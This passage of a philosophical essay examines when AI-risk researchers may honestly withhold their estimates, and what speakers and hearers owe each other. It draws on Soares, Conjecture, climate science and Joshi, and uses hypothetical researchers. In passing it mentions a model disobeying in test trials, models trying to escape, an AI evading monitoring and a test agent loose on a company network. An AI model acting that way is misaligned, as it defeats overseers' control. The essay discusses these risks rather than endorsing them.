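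Soares's main evidence is the response to the blunt book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. This is a good result, but it shows less about politicians, most of whom declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none of them would endorse it publicly at the time. They were being strategically reticent themselves, and unlike a retired general, they had to win elections.

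The dinner is also limited evidence. Soares presumably remembers it because the official's answer was surprising, and a critic in the discussion notes that the anecdote shows which worries some officials share, not how to express them. Another commenter, Buck, warns against presenting contested claims as obvious, because listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots. Soares replies that he doesn't want anyone to pretend a claim is obvious if they don't think it is.

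Soares and a friend also disagree about SB 1047, a Californian bill that he describes as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. The friend, who had helped write it, concluded that a slightly milder version might have survived, while Soares concluded that the bill had been too timid. He argues that politicians such as Ted Cruz had evidently missed the point, because they were attacking AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary young industry. He also thinks it looks "fishy" to ask for annual reports if you believe everyone is going to die. He admits that the evidence fits both views.

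They may also have had different aims. Suppose a mild bill has a 60% chance of passing and would prevent 1% of possible catastrophes, while a strong bill has a 10% chance of passing and would prevent 10% of them. On average, the strong bill would prevent more catastrophes (1% against 0.6%). If its chance of passing were 5%, the mild bill would be slightly better. Nobody knows these numbers well enough to choose between the bills this way. Soares recalls telling the drafters that a blunter bill would be less likely to pass but would improve the public debate, though he warns that this may be hindsight.

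### Conjecture's charge of lying

In 2023 Leahy and Gabe, of the AI company Conjecture, made a harsher accusation. They said that too many people in AI safety thought it would be great to stop progress towards AGI, but considered that infeasible and concluded that they should ask for something feasible instead. These people reasoned that saying anything too extreme would lose them their audience for the feasible request, so they should be tactical while avoiding outright lies. Leahy and Gabe replied that hiding one's beliefs is lying if it "predictably leads people to believe false things", whatever one's intentions.

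Leahy and Gabe mainly criticized support for "responsible scaling policies", under which a company keeps building more powerful models but promises to add safeguards, or to stop, if they become too dangerous. Leahy and Gabe wanted a halt, and said that many supporters of these policies privately agreed. Because these people kept quiet, others kept telling Leahy and Gabe that they were in a minority. Suppose 12 of a senator's 20 advisers would like a halt, but ten of those 12 ask only for safety reports. The senator will think that the two who ask for a halt are radicals. This is a good argument for speaking up, even if none of the ten has lied.

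Some of the people accused said they had nothing to hide. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher whose silence Leahy and Gabe called the "loudest", replied that he often said slower development would be safer, usually adding that it would be costly and politically difficult. According to another reply, many supporters of scaling policies think good regulation could bring the risk well below 10% without a halt. Others feared that a failed attempt to stop AI would make things worse, for example by pushing research into countries with looser rules. In the later discussion of Soares's post, someone compared campaigners who only want AI to "stop" with Iranian leftists who only wanted the Shah to go. People with these opinions may sound cautious because they are unsure what to ask for.

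It is also honest to campaign for a second-best policy. The first commenter on Leahy and Gabe's essay pointed out that someone who wants a $20 hourly minimum wage can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass. She is dishonest only if she misrepresents her preference, which is easy to avoid. One researcher, for example, said he would press a button that stopped all progress towards AGI for 50 years, but didn't think it very important to get everyone to say so in public.

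Marta could tell a senator that she has come to discuss biological weapons, and that she has a bigger worry if he would like to hear it. She could also discuss biological weapons without mentioning her bigger worry, which is extinction. She would be lying if she called biological weapons the greatest danger from AI, or if he asked about extinction and she dismissed it as science fiction. Whether leaving out extinction would mislead him depends on what he can reasonably infer. He will infer nothing about extinction if he asked for a briefing on biological weapons, but if he asked what worries her most, he will conclude that extinction worries her less.

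Vague wording makes it harder to tell when someone is misleading people. In *Fighting falsity*, Aird (2025) argues that people who don't care whether what they say is true often add words like "possibly" so they can deny having committed themselves. Soares similarly objects to the phrase "help mitigate extreme risks", which lets a speaker treat the risks as tiny at one time and large at another. But a hedge can also be accurate, and Ruth would be less honest if she dropped the "10%" and said AI will kill us.

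One commenter on *lying is cowardice not strategy* proposed a narrower definition of lying, on which someone lies if she answers a direct question about the risk of an AI takeover in a way that makes it sound lower than she privately thinks it is. Another commenter tested this definition on Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND. When a senator asked him about apocalyptic risks from AI at a Senate hearing, his answer included "I don't know", which seemed to count as a lie. Someone else watched the recording and noticed that the senator had ended by asking how fast AI was advancing and when such problems might arrive, so Matheny may simply have been unsure of the timing. A further reply was that he had avoided the question, which was hiding rather than lying. That seems the most one could accuse him of. If he thought the danger was credible, he could have added that, but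 none of the commenters knew what he believed.

According to another reply, accusing people of bad faith also does harm, because it becomes impossible to discuss anything with someone whose words you no longer take at face value. If Ruth sincerely prefers gradual regulation, she can't easily prove that she doesn't secretly favour a halt.

### Keeping the truth from people for their own good

A strategist might answer that her listeners are better off without the full claim. Joly Chock and Matheson offer a similar defense of people who smother their testimony. They count smothering as paternalism meant partly to improve what listeners believe, and compare it to judges keeping a defendant's criminal record from a jury because jurors are likely to read too much into it, even though it is true.

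Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, whose account of paternalism they use, thinks that interfering with someone's inquiry in this way is justified if it meets two conditions:

- **Alignment:** the interferer's other reasons, such as moral ones, don't conflict with her aim of improving people's beliefs.
- **Burden of proof:** her evidence makes it highly likely that everyone affected will benefit epistemically.

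Joly Chock and Matheson argue that smothering meets both conditions. A Black woman who hides her husband's violence from outsiders avoids strengthening their false belief about Black men and protects her community from the harm that belief does. Both reasons favor silence, and the outsiders have already shown that they would misunderstand her. Even if she cares mainly about her community, she protects it by preventing the false belief, so improving what outsiders believe is part of her aim.

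Joly Chock and Matheson may be too quick to conclude that the woman's reasons align, since she also has a strong moral reason to speak if silence leaves her and other victims without help. But their two conditions are only sufficient, so her silence could be permissible even if her reasons conflict. They also have a simpler, more convincing argument, which is that it would be implausible to require someone suffering an injustice to give testimony that would only add to it.

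None of this helps Marta much. If she leaves out extinction only to win the senator's vote, she isn't trying to improve his beliefs, so she isn't being paternalistic. Suppose instead that she wants to protect him from mistaking "25%" for a prophecy. He has given no sign that he would make this mistake, and her silence leaves him ignorant of what she considers the greatest danger. She also has a moral reason to tell him, because he votes on behalf of millions of people the danger would affect. Failing the two conditions doesn't prove she is acting wrongly, but it means she needs another defence. The simpler argument doesn't help her either, because the senator hasn't treated her unjustly.

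The comparison with juries makes Marta's position look worse. Judges follow published rules and lawyers can object to their decisions, but nobody checks what Marta decides to keep from a senator. Her case would be stronger if his office had heard the same estimate from her colleague last month and told reporters that lobbyists were predicting the end of the world by Christmas. She would then have evidence of a particular mistake, and could reasonably keep the estimate from that office until someone there was willing to hear it explained.

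### Climate scientists and drama

Climate scientists have argued about reticence for decades. In a court case about car emissions, a lawyer for the manufacturers challenged the NASA climate scientist James Hansen to "name one" glaciologist who publicly agreed that the sea was likely to rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. Hansen couldn't do so on the spot, although he had sensed deep concern about the ice sheets when he talked and wrote to the relevant scientists. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, Hansen (2007) blames this reticence on pressure to be conservative. He noticed that people who called a 1978 warning about the West Antarctic ice sheet alarmist seemed to gain authority by doing so. After he published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group.

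At a conference in the late 1980s, scientists told a journalist that most of them would say in a secret ballot that greenhouse warming was probably already happening. They were bothered that Hansen was telling Congress things "we are reluctant to say ourselves". In 2023, Hendrycks described AI researchers similarly.

Brysse and colleagues reviewed comparisons of climate predictions with later observations, and found that scientists had underestimated changes more often than they had exaggerated them. They call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". In 2001, for example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) predicted that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but satellites measured 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. Fear of attack may explain some of this tendency, and Shanklin thought IPCC authors privately expected worse than they published. But Brysse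 and colleagues mainly blame scientists' own ideals of restraint and dispassion. Many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs partly because it seemed too dramatic, although no industry was pressing them to reject it. A scientist who understates a danger because she thinks drama is unscientific isn't adapting to an incompetent audience, so she isn't smothering her testimony.

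Admitting an omission doesn't always prevent misunderstanding. In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea levels would rise 18 to 59 cm this century. It said the projection left out possible rapid changes in ice sheet flow, which it couldn't model well. Hansen complained that the public took the numbers for a complete forecast anyway.

Later measurements don't clearly favour either caution or boldness. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* reports that in 1996 the IPCC projected a rise of almost 8 cm over 30 years, and the sea rose by 9 cm. The IPCC had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm, so it must have overestimated other contributions by about 1 cm. The IPCC was therefore too cautious about the most alarming part of the forecast, though nearly right about the total. Hansen suggested in 2007 that the ice sheets'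 contribution might double every decade, which would raise the sea by about 5 metres this century, but he admitted that he couldn't prove this rate. Hansen and Kharecha (2025), in *Global Warming Has Accelerated*, acknowledge that ice melt did not speed up in the past decade, though they expect it to.

They also complain that critics dismiss them as an "outlier", and that five of the six climate experts whom an Associated Press reporter usually consulted told him not to write about one of their papers. They suspect that an industry has grown up around the IPCC's approach. But experts who thought the paper was wrong might have given him the same advice. When nobody publicly supports a bold claim, the reason may be reticence or disagreement, and only something like the secret ballot could show which.

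*Reticence, Accuracy and Efficacy* (Oreskes and Lewandowsky, 2015) argues that scientists should aim to be accurate rather than cautious or bold. This is sensible, but easier for people who can compare their forecasts with satellite measurements. Ruth can at least be accurate about what she believes and why.

### A fair and competent audience

The hardest cases are when a speaker adopts a strategy only because she expects ridicule. Suppose Marta would happily tell senators about extinction if she thought they would listen, but talks about biological weapons instead because she expects them to laugh. This is a strategy, because she has weighed her options and chosen one. But she needs it only because of how they would react, so she is also acquiescing to some extent. If they would laugh out of predictable ignorance and go on to form harmful false beliefs, she may be smothering her testimony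 by altering it.

One can try to sort out such cases by asking whether she would still withhold the claim from a fair and competent audience. Such an audience would understand the claim or notice where it didn't, judge it on the evidence, and neither mock nor punish her. If she would, her reason probably has to do with her own aims or the information itself. If she wouldn't, she is keeping quiet because of what she expects from her actual hearers.

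| Reason for reticence | Would she still withhold the claim? |
|---|---|
| Saving credibility | Usually not, unless the claim is a bold one that she isn't sure of |
| Moving an audience by steps | Only until they have learned the basics |
| Protecting dangerous details | Yes |
| Avoiding a race | Often, since rivals who understood her might race harder |
| Keeping access | Not if frankness is all that would cost her the next meeting |

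The test can mislead in both directions. The guests at Soares's dinner would presumably have spoken freely to a fair and competent audience, but the official may have been one. The test therefore shows only what they expected of the official. Soares suspects that many people confuse "this would be uncomfortable to say" with "this would go over badly".

A speaker who would stay quiet in front of any audience does not always do so freely. Hana's contract forbids her to discuss her test results, even with a fair journalist. A scientist who has absorbed her profession's dislike of drama might understate a danger to colleagues who would have welcomed a frank assessment. And Lena, who believes that every large model will try to escape, might avoid a fair and competent audience because it would point out models that have not tried.

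Sometimes it isn't clear what counts as fair. A senator from a state where AI companies employ thousands of people might understand Marta completely, treat her politely and still vote against her because of the jobs. If she doesn't mention extinction because she knows he cares about jobs, that is ordinary politics, and he hasn't wronged her.

The test also fails to separate people who suffer from their hearers' mistakes from people who exploit those mistakes. If Colin's managers judged testing on its merits, they would pay for it without being frightened, and he could tell them that he puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%. He keeps quiet only because they don't. But he is getting the tests he wants, and his managers have more to complain about than he does, because they are paying for those tests out of a fear that he thinks is baseless.

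## What speakers and hearers owe each other

Colin's managers are paying for tests out of a fear that he thinks is baseless, and he could tell them so in a minute. According to the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi, in *Why It's OK to Speak Your Mind*, people have a moral duty, and not just a right, to share what they know. With some details from a later paper, *The Epistemic Significance of Social Pressure*, his argument runs roughly as follows:

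1. People get most of their evidence from one another, so their beliefs can be only as good as the pool of evidence their community shares.
2. Everyone benefits from this pool, so everyone has a duty to help maintain it.
3. Social pressure against a conclusion keeps evidence for that conclusion out of the pool, which leaves people with a lopsided selection.
4. So people have a duty to share their evidence even when there is social pressure not to.

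Joshi illustrates the third premise with three engineers who look after a dam. Local politicians are proud of it, so nobody likes to hear it criticised. All three know the same two reasons to think the dam will hold. Each also knows a different reason to think it will break: unusually heavy rain, a badly designed spillway, or a poorly maintained outlet pipe. If every reason has equal weight, each engineer sees two reasons against one and sensibly concludes that the dam will hold. Between them they have three reasons to think it will break, but they never find out.

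None of these engineers is hiding a fear, so even an anonymous poll would find nobody worried. A researcher can therefore have evidence to contribute even if it hasn't changed her own mind. For example, she may think AI is safe but have seen one disturbing test, or fear catastrophe but have seen a reassuring one.

Joshi also thinks an engineer who knows about the pressure should be less sure that the dam will hold, even before she hears anything new. Similarly, a safety team that makes life hard for sceptics should be less confident in its fears, and a company that makes life hard for worriers should be less confident that its models are safe.

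### Hannon's objections

In *Is There a Duty to Speak Your Mind?*, Hannon limits the duty to sharing evidence, not every opinion, on matters of some importance. People must share their evidence in good faith, but they may pick their battles, and they needn't speak if doing so would probably get them killed, fired or seriously harmed. They should, however, be willing to "lose some standing" in their social group.

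Hannon agrees that the shared pool of evidence matters but has several objections to Joshi's duty to contribute to it. Joshi says the duty doesn't cover sharing evidence when the speaker has nothing to lose. An engineer with doubts about a dam would then have no such duty to voice them if nobody minded hearing them, which is hard to believe. Hannon thinks the duty gets stronger as the speaker has less to lose. That seems right, though pressure can still matter because evidence that people are afraid to share is more likely to be missing from the pool.

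He also asks why people must speak up but needn't edit Wikipedia, since both would improve the pool. He suggests the answer may depend on how much damage there would be if nobody did it. For some AI employees, a simpler answer is that nobody else can do it for them, as others can with Wikipedia. Priya, for example, is the only person who can report what happened in her tests.

A more serious worry is what Hannon, following John Greco, calls "testimonial garbage". Conspiracy theorists sincerely believe they have evidence. If the duty to speak covers whatever seems to the speaker to be evidence, they have a duty to spread their theories. If it covers only genuine evidence, people often can't tell whether they have the duty.

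Speaking may also achieve nothing. Some people have made up their minds, and some will believe a claim even less if it comes from a group they dislike. Hannon accepts Joshi's reply that undecided bystanders may still listen. Ruth might persuade the new engineer in the room even if she never persuades her director.

Hannon also suggests that opposite pressures in different communities can balance out. The public may well hear both sides about AI, since people who worry about it are under pressure in some places and sceptics in others. But this doesn't help a team that must soon decide whether to release a model if all its members are under the same pressure.

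### Rising costs and thin evidence

These limits excuse Inés, who could lose her job and her visa, but they don't obviously excuse Ruth, who risks some teasing and a little influence. The case of an engineer who would lose her job but could find another within a week is less clear. Losing a job matters mainly because of how it affects a person's life, so the engineer probably has more of a duty to speak than Inés does.

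Lackey argues in *The Duty to Object* (2018) that whether someone must object to a claim depends partly on what others in the conversation do and on their own social status. If five people saw the same test result and one has reported it, the other four have much less reason to take the risk of speaking up. A famous scientist near retirement has less to lose than a junior colleague and is more likely to be listened to, so it seems fair to expect more of her.

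In hard cases, it is better to ask what the speaker's evidence would add to the pool than to weigh her loss against the disaster she could help prevent. We can ask Ruth and Colin the same question about their evidence, whereas weighing the loss against the disaster would make the duty depend on how dangerous AI is. Ruth's figure for the danger is a hundred times Colin's, and almost any sacrifice might seem worth a small chance of saving everyone.

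Priya's test results would add a lot. Owen, who has a bad feeling about the next model, has much less to offer. He might mention the feeling if a colleague asked, and should say that it is only a feeling, but he has no duty to risk his career for it. Thin evidence still deserves a hearing when speaking carries little risk. In the dam example, the three engineers' worries together should change everybody's mind, even though each worry alone is too weak to change the mind of the engineer who has it.

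Speakers can also wrong their hearers by keeping quiet. In *Engaging Epistemically with the Other*, Carmona (2022) describes "testimonial void", in which someone withholds information because she wrongly assumes, through prejudice or carelessness, that the hearer couldn't do anything useful with it. In *The Godfather*, Michael Corleone stops telling his wife Kay about the family business, although she coped well when he told her earlier. A researcher who decides without evidence that politicians are too stupid to understand a probability treats them much the same way.

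Carmona's remedy is for speakers to test their doubts about a hearer by asking her questions or telling her a little at a time. Priya had good reason to doubt the sales team, who had already told a customer that a model was alive. Even so, she could tell one of them that the model disobeyed in 3 trials out of 200 and ask what he would say to a customer about it.

### What hearers owe

Hannon ends by suggesting that philosophers should worry less about individuals' duty to speak up despite the risks and more about reducing those risks. That puts more of the burden on hearers, as Dotson also does. In *Receptive Publics*, Habgood-Coote, Ashton and El Kassar use the term "Listening Problem" for the difficulty public debate has in taking in ideas properly.

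Joshi and McKenna argue in *The Duty to Listen* that if people have a duty to speak because of the shared pool of evidence, they also have a duty to listen, because evidence that nobody takes in does no good. Listening well means giving good evidence the weight it deserves, spotting bad arguments and helping the speaker put her case in its strongest form. It doesn't require believing her. They quote John Stuart Mill, who wanted people to have their opinions "vigorously and earnestly contested".

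Someone who hears a claim about AI risk can show competence in four ways, none of which requires her to believe it:

- **Restate the claim before judging it.** This lets the speaker correct a misunderstanding.
- **Ask what evidence would change the estimate, and say what would change her own.** This treats the speaker as someone who could know something.
- **Admit what she cannot follow.** On Dotson's definition, a hearer who notices the gaps in her understanding is still competent.
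- **Reject the claim, if she does, without ridicule.** Otherwise the next person may not speak.

These duties vary by job. A journalist should read an estimate back to the speaker, with its deadline, before printing it. That would probably have stopped one writer from turning Hubinger's "within the next decade" into "by 2030". A reviewer should name the step she rejects and ask whether she would demand as much proof for the opposite conclusion. Officials often can't follow the technical argument, and when they can't, they should say so and ask for someone who can explain it.

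Managers have to act first because they control pay and promotion. Carmona thinks people feel safe sharing risky testimony only when hearers show that they are willing and able to take it in. A manager could begin each release meeting by asking everyone, worried or not, for the fact that counts most against their own opinion. At the dam, the answers to that question would have revealed all three dangers.

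Fricker suggests that hearers who doubt their own judgement of a speaker can make it more tentative, suspend it or look for more evidence. Carmona thinks it best to look for evidence, for instance by asking questions, because people who suspend judgement usually go on to act as if they had disbelieved the speaker. In her example, a physics teacher called Magan has the impression that Neetu, the only girl in his class, hasn't understood her group's project. Before marking her down, he asks her something she could answer only if she had understood it, and she answers well.

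### Two answers to Ruth

Farah decides when Ruth's company releases its models. Ruth tells Farah that she thinks there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next twenty years, and asks for an extra month to test the next model.

Suppose Farah first repeats what she has understood, that a catastrophe probably won't happen but has a one in ten chance. Ruth adds that the figure covers all AI, not only the next model. Farah asks how she reached it, and Ruth gives her the three estimates she multiplied together. Farah accepts the first two, 0.5 each. But she thinks people would almost certainly notice a dangerous AI in time, so she cuts the third, the chance that nobody stops it, from 0.4 to 0.04, which lowers the overall chance to 1%. She admits that she couldn't follow Ruth's point about how an AI might evade monitoring, and asks Ruth to write it down.

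Ruth asks Farah what would change her mind. Farah says that if the security team went a week without noticing a test agent loose on the company's own network, she would raise her last estimate to 0.2 and the total to 5%. Farah orders that exercise but refuses the extra month.

Ruth has not got what she asked for, and Farah may be making a terrible mistake, but Farah has treated her fairly. Ruth now knows which step they disagree about, and the exercise may show that one of them is wrong.

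Now suppose Farah hears "10%" and asks whether Ruth has been watching *Terminator* again. Everyone laughs. Farah says the company needs engineers, not prophets, and moves on to the launch date. Her decision about the extra month is the same, and her private estimate may also be 1%. But she hasn't found out what Ruth meant, and everyone else in the room has seen that people who raise such worries get mocked. If Farah knows the arguments well and was just being rude, Ruth's silence at the next meeting may not be smothering, but Farah has still treated her badly.

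Farah could also fail politely. She could thank Ruth for raising such an important concern, ask her nothing, and forget about it by lunchtime.

Hearers owe Colin the same treatment. If he tells a worried team leader that he puts the chance at 0.1%, she should ask which of Ruth's estimates he thinks is too high before she concludes that he doesn't care about safety.

### When mockery is fair

Being laughed at is a mild penalty, and people can't expect to speak without risking any social penalty. Elford thinks penalties do less harm when the person who suffers them can see them as legitimate, since she is then less likely to give in to a standard she rejects. He describes two ways she might accept a penalty without giving up her belief.

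A speaker may be able to accept other people's reason for wanting her to stay silent if they object to the consequences of her speaking and not to the belief itself. Elford imagines Sally, who hands out leaflets against abortion. If her neighbours shun her because they find her opinion immoral, she can't accept their reason while she still holds the opinion. But if someone has been bombing abortion clinics nearby, and her neighbours think leaflets are irresponsible at such a time, she could agree with them while still holding her opinion.

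Likewise, if Ruth announced her 10% to a class of eight-year-olds, she could accept a colleague's anger. It would be different if her colleagues told Colin to keep his 0.1% to himself because complacency will get everyone killed. Their objection would assume that he is wrong about the danger, even though it would seem to be about the consequences of his speaking. Someone who tells Ruth to be quiet because she is frightening people away from a harmless technology makes the same mistake.

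The other is that a group has a strong interest in a shared message. A journalist may accept a penalty for publicly contradicting his newspaper's editorial line. Similarly, a charity that campaigns against extinction could refuse to make Colin its spokesman, but a company doesn't need its programmers to agree about extinction. Elford favours laws against workplace discrimination over beliefs, with clear exceptions for groups that depend on shared beliefs. Unlike most whistleblower laws, these could protect Colin as well as Ruth.

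Some mockery penalises people for holding a belief, however good their reasons. Saint-Croix (2025), in *Epistemic Virtue Signaling and the Double Bind of Testimonial Injustice*, discusses remarks that "only idiots would believe" something, which warn hearers that they will lose standing if they believe it. Joshi similarly distinguishes pressure that depends on the quality of someone's evidence from pressure that depends only on her conclusion. Criticising a study for sloppy statistics is normal science, but punishing researchers for a careful study because its result is unpopular makes everyone's evidence worse.

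Mockery is fair criticism if it identifies a mistake that the target could recognise by her own standards, and if the mocker would laugh just as readily at the same mistake on his own side. It is fair to mock a forecaster who has predicted disaster "within two years" every year for a decade, or a sceptic who keeps saying AI can't do something shortly before it does. Calling someone a "doomer" or a "shill" doesn't identify a mistake. Ng's joke about overpopulation on Mars is borderline, because he had an argument but the joke alone doesn't give it.

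Who makes the joke also matters. A joke from Farah harms Ruth more than the same joke from a friend, because Farah has power over her career. Many small jokes can add up to a heavy penalty. Elford holds that people wrong others when they foreseeably and avoidably help to create a culture that pushes those others into acquiescence. So someone who makes the tenth *Terminator* joke of the week can't excuse it by saying that a single joke does no harm.

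### Too many warnings

An official who receives forty alarming claims a week can't spend half an hour on each, because that would take twenty hours. Joshi and McKenna acknowledge that time and memory are scarce, and the duty they defend leaves people some choice about how to fulfil it. She can save time without ridiculing anyone by saying "I haven't looked into this", which is quick and honest.

But she needs some way to choose. If she gave the most time to the largest disasters, people with no evidence could get a hearing by predicting more deaths. She would do better to favour claims that come with new evidence, from people in a position to have it, about something she can affect. She could spend two minutes on each of the forty, then half an hour each on the best four and on one picked at random from the rest. This would take just under four hours, and the random choice would help her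 notice if she was dismissing good warnings.

A hearer can also rely on experts. Joshi accepts that experts can sometimes tell the public in advance to disregard misleading evidence, such as a small study that links a vaccine to autism. Social pressure against spreading such a study may even do good. But no single group of experts covers AI catastrophe, and experts can be under pressure themselves. Joshi imagines a dictatorship called Utopia, where economists who report bad news disappear. A sensible visitor would believe Utopia's weather forecasters but not its economists, even if she could find no errors in their graphs. An official who plans to ask an AI company's staff whether a warning is sound should first find out what would happen to them if they said yes.
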